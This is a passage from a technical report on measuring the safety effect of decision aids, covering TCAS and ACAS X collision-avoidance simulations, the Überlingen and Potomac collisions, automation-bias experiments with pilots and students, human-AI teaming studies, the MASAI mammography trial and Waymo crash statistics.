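Suppose 90% of crews comply, independently of each other. When two TCAS aircraft meet, both crews comply in 81% of cases, one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%. The combined ratio is 0.81 × 1.59% + 0.18 × 9.61% + 0.01 × 100% = 4.0%. The ratio against an unequipped intruder is 0.9 × 12.29% + 0.1 × 100% = 21.1%. If half of the near collisions that would occur without TCAS involve an unequipped intruder, the overall ratio is 12.5%.

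| Crews that comply | Both aircraft have TCAS | Unequipped intruder | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 21.2% | 47.4% | 34.3% |

TCAS greatly reduces the risk in every row, but the overall ratio is five times higher at 60% compliance than at 100%. Most of the increase comes from encounters in which nobody responds. The software version matters much less than compliance. When one crew ignores its advisory, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 lowers the ratio only from 9.85% to 9.61%.

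### What pilots actually do

The compliance rates in the table are assumptions, but radar can measure real ones, because aircraft transmit their resolution advisories to the ground. Kuchar and Drumm report that during eight months of monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of pilots' responses to a "climb" advisory were as prompt and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. In 63%, the pilot maneuvered in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24%, in the wrong direction.

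Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used a looser standard, counting a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this measure, pilots complied in 56% of 80,955 encounters recorded near large American airports. The rate fell to 29% when the advisory told them to reverse their vertical direction, and to 7% when they were also approaching one of two parallel runways.

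These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Pilots on parallel approaches can often see the other aircraft and know that it will stay on its own path. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of resolution advisories in the United States occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots may comply more often when a collision is imminent, although a sample of mostly safe encounters cannot establish how much more often.

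A simulation that gives every crew the same average compliance rate can underestimate collision risk. Londner and Moss tested this with nearly four million simulated encounters. In one set of runs, every crew that received an initial "climb" or "descend" advisory had a 66% chance of complying. In another, the chance depended on the encounter, including whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's direction. The estimated collision risk was higher in the second set, even though its compliance rates came from the same data. The average rate had overstated compliance in the encounters where complying would have helped most.

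Suppose, for example, that two equally common kinds of encounter each produce 100 near collisions without the aid. In the first, 90% of crews comply, and complying halves the risk, so 55 near collisions remain. In the second, only 40% comply, but complying removes 95% of the risk, so 62 remain. The true ratio of near collisions with the aid to those without it is 117/200, or 59%. Applying the average compliance of 65% to both kinds would leave about 106 near collisions, a ratio of 53%, which overstates the aid's benefit.

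The pilot's response time also affects how well TCAS works. Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large drone whose pilot sits on the ground and may respond late. Kuchar and Drumm report that the ratio rose sharply once the delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds. With a long enough delay, TCAS could cause more near collisions than it prevented.

### Encounters outside the model

A risk ratio also depends on which encounters the simulator runs. The same version of TCAS, 7.0, gives noticeably different results with three encounter models that Espindle and colleagues compare:

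| Encounter model | Both crews comply | One crew ignores the advisory | Unequipped intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| US, updated in the early 1990s | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

When only one crew responds, the European ratios are about twice as high as the American ones. One reason is that a smaller share of aircraft flies level in the European model, 35% to 55% compared with 60% to 75% in the newer American one. TCAS measures an intruder's position only once a second, so its estimates lag behind a sudden climb or descent. A regulator should not use one continent's ratio for the other, although neither set of figures is wrong.

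The 2008 model omits some situations entirely. It contains only pairs of aircraft, at least one of them under air traffic control, and its lowest altitude band starts 1,000 feet above the ground. The software that searched the radar data was designed to find encounters that TCAS "would be expected to safely resolve". This makes sense for comparing two versions of TCAS, but it leaves out cases that neither version can handle, such as an intruder whose transponder has failed. Analysts have to add those cases separately, by multiplying the probability of each failure by the risk of a near collision when it happens.

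The risk ratio also takes the number of encounters as given. American aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours in the radar data, seven times as often as aircraft in the European data. At these rates, an aircraft with TCAS in American airspace, meeting only unequipped intruders, would have about as many near collisions per hour as an aircraft without TCAS in Europe. (Airliners have fewer than this average, because most American encounters occur at low altitude away from the main airports.)

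Airspace can change partly because an aid was introduced. Suppose TCAS has a ratio of 12.5%, but controllers and planners gradually accept closer spacing because they know aircraft carry it. If encounters double, the true ratio compared with never having had TCAS is 25%. This effect can't be measured from the radar data, because most large airliners already carried TCAS when Lincoln Laboratory collected the data.

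### Überlingen and the reversal logic

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller who had let them come too close told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Russian crew and an instruction to descend to the DHL crew. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

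TCAS can reverse its advisories when an encounter gets worse. If it had told the Russian crew of the Tu-154 to descend and the DHL crew of the 757 to climb, both would probably have complied. Kuchar and Drumm explain that it did not because only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Tu-154, could start a reversal. The Tu-154's computer was still projecting the climb it had advised, and until the last few seconds that projection showed the aircraft missing the 757. Even if the 757 had been able to start a reversal, it probably would not have done so, because the rules also required the aircraft to be at least 100 feet apart vertically, and they were closer than that throughout.

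European researchers had found the weakness by modelling in early 2000, two years before the Überlingen collision, but only monitoring of real flights showed how often it mattered. Investigators identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft moved against its advisory, no reversal followed, and a collision or near miss resulted. From these, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years.

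That estimate is hard to reconcile with the simulations. Lincoln Laboratory calculated that without TCAS, Europe would have a mid-air collision about every three years. If both figures were right, this weakness alone would cause three quarters as many collisions as Europe would have without the system, yet the simulated European ratios are between 2% and 23%. At least one figure must be badly wrong. Ten events are a small sample for estimating an annual rate, but they were enough to identify a fault worth fixing.

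Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If it is not, the computer projects the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead. The new version also drops the 100-foot condition. With both changes, TCAS would have issued a reversal over Überlingen whichever aircraft was in charge. Lincoln Laboratory tested the new logic by rerunning encounters in which one crew disobeyed. Among the encounters where the change made a difference, it increased the vertical distance in 92%, prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%.

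Monitoring also led to the other main change in version 7.1, the clearer "Level off" advisory described earlier. Simulations in which pilots always comply, or never do, would not have shown that real pilots were misunderstanding the old advisory.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its intended successor, ACAS X, they specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, high for a near collision and low for an alert. A computer then calculated the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for each situation. The resulting table stays fixed in flight. ACAS X is a borderline AI component because its behaviour comes from optimising against a model, not directly from examples, although the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the algorithms as based on machine learning.

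The airliner version, ACAS Xa, also uses ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position at least once a second. The NTSB report, citing a 2021 International Civil Aviation Organization document, says FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% and reduces alerts by 65%. The studies compared the two collision avoidance systems in simulations using sets of real-world encounters.

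The 20% improvement is relative to TCAS, so the risk with ACAS Xa is 0.8 times the risk with TCAS. If the overall risk with TCAS is 12.5% of the risk with no aid, the figure for ACAS Xa would be about 10%. A field comparison could hardly confirm this, because detecting so small a difference would take centuries of flights.

Weaknesses in a simulation also matter more when it is used to optimise the logic. If the model assumes that pilots always comply, the computer may choose a descent because it gives slightly more distance, even though real pilots would be more likely to follow a climb. Londner and Moss warn of this kind of error. A fixed pilot model would also miss a possible benefit of optimisation, which is that pilots who receive 65% fewer alerts may take the remaining ones more seriously. In the mixture calculated above, raising compliance from 60% to 90% would prevent far more near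 collisions than a 20% improvement in the logic.

No airline had operational experience to settle these questions when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The standards for ACAS Xa had been complete since 2018, but European regulators did not recognise them until March 2025. Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to install a system they could not certify in Europe.

### The collision over the Potomac

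On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. It sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert nineteen seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb.

TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, and the collision happened at about 300 feet. The designers set such limits so that aircraft waiting on the runway would not trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of these false alarms, but the limits stayed the same. Airlines tell pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the jet's crew could only look for the helicopter, at night, while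 turning towards the runway. TCAS did not cause or prevent this accident, and an encounter model that starts at 1,000 feet could not have included it.

The investigators simulated the alerts that other equipment would have given. A cockpit system that receives ADS-B broadcasts would have warned the jet's crew of traffic straight ahead, below them and three miles away, 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar to the jet. The app on the helicopter crew's tablets could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision.

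These simulations reproduce alerts, not what the pilots would have done after hearing them. An extra 40 seconds would have given the jet's crew a much better chance of finding the helicopter, but the investigators' other simulations address the chance of a near collision more directly. They compared several changes with the jet's TCAS as it was:

| Simulated change | Reduction in near-collision risk | Risk ratio |
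|---|---|---|
| TCAS with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 65% | below 0.35 |
| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 90% | below 0.10 |
| A developmental ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with no change to the jet | more than 50% | below 0.50 |

Simply replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would have done less, because ACAS Xa currently has the same altitude limits. ACAS Xa would have given its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, according to slides by the investigator Wagner (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

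The ratios in the table apply to encounters like this one and are not average effects. Lower limits would produce advisories, some of them unnecessary, during thousands of ordinary landings, and a sudden climb near a busy runway has its own risks. Even a traffic advisory can disrupt a landing. When two airline crews flew the same approach in a simulator, one captain heard the alert, began looking for traffic, found that the aircraft was too high, and abandoned the landing. Before changing the limits, regulators would need a simulation of ordinary low-altitude traffic that counts the near collisions advisories cause as well as those they prevent.

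The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that equipment to receive ADS-B tops the list. Others concern ACAS X, including its altitude limits and its helicopter version. The NTSB cannot make rules, and when it published the report, the FAA required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position but none to receive the broadcasts. The FAA had already permanently closed the helicopter corridor that the Black Hawk had been using, Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. The closure reduces encounters, so it protects aircraft whether or not they carry better equipment.

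## Experiments with operators: the person alone against the person with the aid

Simulations of TCAS rely on assumptions about how pilots respond to the system's advice. In experiments, researchers measure how people respond to an aid by giving them the same task with and without it. They can assign the aid at random and make it fail on purpose to see whether people notice.

### Why a second check may add little

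Suppose an operator working alone misses 5% of hazards, and an aid misses 2%. If the operator acts on everything the aid flags, a hazard gets through only when the aid misses it and the operator then misses it too:

joint miss rate = aid's miss rate × probability that the person also misses what the aid missed

If an operator alone misses 5% of hazards, an aid misses 2%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05), one-fiftieth of the operator's rate alone. But if the operator misses 60% of the hazards that the aid misses, the joint rate is 1.2%. With the same operator, an aid that misses 10% of hazards gives a joint rate of 6%, which is worse than having no aid. An aid that misses 8.3% would break even.

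Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the version of this calculation that assumes independent errors to criticise a laboratory-safety test in which AI models counted as unsafe if they found fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%, the two together miss 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour is right that an imperfect aid can be useful. He accepts that the danger is greatest when people defer to wrong outputs, but expects the errors of an advisory aid to be largely unrelated to human lapses, which needs testing.

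Errors can coincide because some hazards are hard for both the person and the aid to spot. Such errors make the aid less useful but cannot make it harmful, because the operator would have missed those hazards anyway. In the example with a 6% joint miss rate, the operator working alone would have missed only 5%. The operator would therefore have caught at least one more hazard in a hundred without the aid, so the aid must have changed how the operator works.

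*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens to engineers who review a hazard analysis written by AI. In this theory, they think within the AI system's categories, spend most of their effort checking its findings instead of looking for gaps, and doubt any hazard it did not list. Siddique estimates, but did not measure, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort. Siddique suggests that engineers finish their own analysis before they see the AI system's. This is practical for a document but rarely for a cockpit warning, because the crew may have only seconds to act.

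The formula also assumes that operators act on every true warning and that the aid gives no false ones. Suppose a million flights contain 1,000 hazards. Operators alone miss 50, and with the first aid they miss 12, which is 38 fewer. If they ignore 4% of the true warnings, they miss another 39 hazards, which cancels the improvement.

False alarms can also cancel the saving. If the aid gives a false alarm on 1% of flights without a hazard, it will give about 10,000 false alarms, or ten for every true warning. The saving disappears if one in 260 of these leads the crew to do something as dangerous as missing a hazard. The harm from false alarms depends on how people respond to them, though Radpour treats them as mere friction.

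### Students at a simulated flight task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on identical events. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

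Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It was a scripted program, not an AI component. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The aid was correct on 88 events, gave no message on six and a wrong instruction on six. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is called an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is called a commission error.

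| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no message (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not print the 6.0, but it is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

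The aid reduced errors overall, from 16.3 to 11.3 per 100 events, a risk ratio of 0.69. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only for the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid caused about six errors per student on those events and prevented about 11 on the other 88.

The aid does more harm than good if an error on the 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the other 88. That could easily be true of a real aid, because unusual situations are often both the most dangerous and the ones it handles badly.

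The 3% figure makes unaided people look more reliable than they were. Students without the aid got 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong, even though they had no way to tell these events from the six unannounced ones. The error rates differ partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, even the wrong button, since it meant the student had noticed something. The comparison between the groups is still fair because both were scored the same way.

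On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who said it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and according to the article, they tend to put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. In later laboratory studies, some people who followed wrong advice did not fully check the other instruments, some checked them but discounted what they read, and others looked at the contradicting instrument without taking it in.

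### A second person and better training

Skitka's group tested whether a second person would catch the errors that one person makes by relying too much on an aid, and found that pairs did no better than individuals. Another 144 students did the flight task either alone or in pairs, with the co-pilot in each pair helping to watch for events while also doing multiplication problems. On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%, so two people, like a person and an aid, may tend to miss the same events.

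The researchers also tried several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because it is easier to remember to question a message than to notice that one is missing.

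### Professional pilots

Airline pilots, who might be more careful than students, also made errors with an automated aid in a trial described by Aviation Today. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed a false engine-fire message and reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

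That trial had no unaided group, so it demonstrates a commission error but not the aid's average effect. In another study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. Aviation Today presents this as evidence of over-reliance, but a fair test of the aid would also need a scenario with a real fire, in which the faster shutdown might save the aircraft.

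Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft would rely less on an aid if they expected to answer for their decisions. The scenarios gave the pilots chances to make both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

### More automation helps until it breaks down

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. These degrees ranged from gathering or analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. Most of the aids were conventional, and the participants were students in 14 of the experiments.

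Because few of the experiments reported comparable effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means more automation always went with a higher score on the measure, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
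| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance but make people worse at taking over. Tau measures how consistent the direction of a difference is, not its size, so these figures can't show whether the gain outweighs the loss. An analyst would also need to know how often the automation breaks down and how much harm a mistake then causes.

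The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across six such experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A sharper trade-off is plausible, because people who no longer choose actions have less reason to follow the situation. But the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others did not test a breakdown, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating.

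Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, question more broadly whether anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. If they are right, a designer should test for the trade-off in a particular control room or cockpit rather than assume it will occur.

### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

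People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI system working alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). For tasks that involved choosing between set options, g was −0.27.

The first of these results is the relevant one for a regulator deciding whether to give an aid to crews who now work without one. The second matters when full automation is a real option, or when somebody claims that keeping a person in charge will make an AI system safer.

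The result also depended on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI system did, the combination performed worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54), although people still did better with the system than without it.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
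|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI system was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The joint miss formula does not cover this problem, because it assumes that a hazard is avoided once either the person or the AI has spotted it. When their answers conflict, someone has to choose between them.

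This is moderately encouraging for expert operators, who are often better than an aid at judging unusual situations. But it also suggests that human review may start to remove some of the benefit as AI components overtake operators at particular tasks. Explaining the AI system's answer or displaying its confidence, both common attempts to improve the review, made no significant difference on average.

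The averages should not be applied directly to a cockpit. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and chance accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between results, so the effect in any one setting may be very different from the average. The experiments also predate current AI models. Most measured accuracy or quality over many ordinary cases, whereas an accident may depend on one rare case.

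### Spending a safety gain on more traffic

A more recent trial, in air traffic control, used an AI-supported "digital controller" developed by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It can carry out some tasks by itself and coordinates with the human controller on who does what. In simulations, teams of one human and one digital controller handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector of airspace, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. This result measures capacity, and the article gives no error counts that would show an effect on safety.

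An aid that makes a controller's job easier can reduce mistakes or let the controller handle more aircraft. People and organisations sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking on more risk, which can cancel some or all of the improvement. Researchers call this risk compensation.

Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft, which form 190 pairs. Raising traffic by 25%, to 25 aircraft, increases the number of pairs to 300. If the aid cuts the chance of a dangerous conflict in each pair by 30%, the expected number of conflicts still rises by 11% (0.7 × 300 / 190 ≈ 1.11). The risk for each aircraft falls by about 12%, because there are 25% more aircraft. If traffic had stayed the same, the expected number of conflicts would have fallen by 30%.

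Handling extra traffic has benefits, such as fewer delays, so an airspace authority might reasonably accept more conflicts in the sector. But anyone making a safety claim should state which measure they use and how much traffic they assume.

The heavier load matters most if the digital controller fails, because the human must then manage 25 aircraft without it, when the old limit was 20. Over-reliance and lost awareness would also make the takeover harder. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing teams with and without the aid, with 20 and with 25 aircraft, and then switching the aid off without warning.

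DLR also built an assistant that suggests alternate routes and diversion airports to pilots. The pilots wanted to know why it recommended an option and what its limits were. Explaining this may make them more willing to use the assistant, but the results Vaccaro and her colleagues collected are a reason not to assume that explanations will reduce errors.

### Skills that fade over years

In most experiments, people use the aid for only an hour or two, which is too little time to detect a slow decline in their ability to work without it.

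*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots for a decline in manual flying skills. The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation was available, graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, mostly without trouble.

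The pilots' thinking skills had held up less well. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to practise reasoning and troubleshooting or they will lose those skills. His team recommended more practice, in the air or in simulators, and some airlines now encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. This implies that pilots can limit the loss, though they would have to give up the aid's full benefit on some flights.

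The test included sixteen pilots, enough to reveal a large problem but too few to measure a small one. It assessed their skills at the time, so it does not show what those skills would have been after a career in less automated aircraft.

Skill loss complicates the choice of comparator. In the earlier example, the operator misses 5% of hazards alone and the aid misses 2%. Suppose that after ten years with the aid, the operator would miss 10% of hazards alone, and misses 80% of those that the aid misses. The joint miss rate has risen from 1.2% to 1.6%. An experiment that switches the aid off for half of today's operators would compare 1.6% with 10%, a risk ratio of 0.16. Compared with never having introduced the aid, the ratio is 1.6% to 5%, or 0.32. The aid helps either way, but the experiment makes it look twice as effective because the operators working without it have already lost skill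 from using it.

The first ratio is the right one for deciding whether to remove the aid now. The second indicates whether introducing the aid was a good idea, and is more useful to an organisation that has not yet introduced one.

### What simulators leave out

Experiments could exaggerate automation bias, because people may check less carefully than they would in flight. The students in Skitka's experiments took part for course credit, and a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine in a simulator puts nobody in danger. Accountability had no effect on the bias, which is a reason to doubt that higher stakes would remove it, but answering to a researcher puts much less pressure on people than being responsible for passengers.

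Boredom probably works in the other direction. Skitka's trials lasted about eight minutes and kept the students busy with the joystick throughout. A crew on a long flight, or an operator on a night shift, may have nothing to do for hours before something goes wrong, and the trials give little information about how closely they would be paying attention by then.

Aids also fail far more often in the laboratory than in real use. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes. A certified aid may work correctly for years, so its users have much less reason to check it. Other experiments have found that a failure changes how people use an aid more than a period of good performance does. Participants may therefore become more careful after the aid first fails, which would affect how they respond to later failures.

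Researchers can avoid this by giving each participant a long period of correct advice and then a single failure, but each person supplies only one observation. If 8 of 20 pilots miss the failure, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. If the aid misses 10% of hazards and pilots miss 19% to 64% of those, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.4%. If pilots alone miss 5%, the experiment could not establish whether the aid helps or harms.

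## Trials and staged introductions: AI components with measured field outcomes

Simulator experiments rarely last long enough to show how people behave after months with an aid. Real operation can show this, but evaluators have to arrange the comparison before the aid goes into service, because afterwards everyone may be using it. Most AI components with measured outcomes are used outside aviation, nuclear power and defence, in fields where cancers, road crashes or close encounters between ships happen often enough to measure.

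### Lotteries, staggered starts and silent running

Researchers can choose by lottery which patients, ships or airports get an aid. Apart from the aid, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the aid's average effect. Analysts should keep all participants in their assigned groups, even those who switched the aid off, because those participants may differ from the rest.

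A trial underestimates an aid's effect if the aid also protects those without it. Suppose half of a fleet gets a collision-avoidance system that prevents 80% of collisions whenever at least one of the two aircraft carries it. Collisions fall from 10 to 2 among equipped aircraft, and from 10 to 6 among unequipped aircraft, because half of the aircraft they meet are equipped. The trial gives a risk ratio of 2/6, or 0.33, but equipping the whole fleet would give 2/10, or 0.2, compared with equipping none of it. Assigning the aid to whole regions reduces this spillover but leaves fewer units to randomise.

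An operator that intends to equip every site can still randomise the order in which they receive the aid. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without the aid, and groups of them switch to it at fixed intervals until all of them have it. On any date during the rollout, analysts can compare the sites that have switched with those still waiting, and each site with its own past. Difference-in-differences uses the same logic, but here the order of adoption is random.

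If the supplier updates the software halfway through a staggered trial, the early sites will have used both versions and the last sites only the new one, so the estimated effect may not apply to either version. An aid can also look harmful because it improves reporting. If it cuts near misses from 100 to 70, but its alerts raise the share that crews report from 50% to 80%, reported near misses rise from 50 to 56.

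In shadow operation, the aid runs but nobody sees its advice, as in Piedmont's flights with a hidden TCAS display. Researchers compare the advice with what crews did to learn how often the aid would have warned, how early, and which dangers it would have missed, without exposing anybody to its mistakes. If it would have sounded in time for 40 of 50 serious conflicts, it could have prevented at most 40. Shadow operation can't show how many it would actually have prevented or caused. Disagreements between the aid and the crew are also hard to interpret. If the aid would have stopped a take-off that ended safely, it may have been wrong, or the crew may have been lucky.

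### Breast screening in Sweden

One of the largest randomised trials of an AI decision aid took place in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI component scored each examination for risk. Examinations with the highest score still went to two radiologists and the others to one, who could also see what the software had detected.

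The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial used this outcome because finding more cancers at screening does not prove benefit, as some would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

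| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The risk ratio for interval cancer was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse by more than a stated margin, here 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so AI support is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than a fifth. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI support and 93 without, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

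A trial with the usual power to detect a 12% reduction would need about 1,025 interval cancers in the standard group. This would require about 1.2 million women in total, eleven times as many as took part.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would have been found later or not at all. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

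The result also comes from a single version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which matter more, the two versions were practically equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

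Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came close to shadow operation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study's radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a joint review even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This solves part of the problem with disagreements because somebody checks the cases that only the software flagged, whereas nobody can re-examine a moment in a cockpit.

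### Robotaxis and human drivers

No randomised trial has tested robotaxis, but they have driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. A Waymo car replaces a human operator instead of advising one. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no driver on board in five American urban areas up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
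|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

A count of three has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is between about 85% and 99% if the expected figure is right. There were 15 crashes with injuries at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. One likely reason is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

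The expected figures come from police records of crashes in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo's analysts gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and left out freeways. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The weighting also matters, because the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Even against the Los Angeles rate, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have 73% fewer injury crashes.

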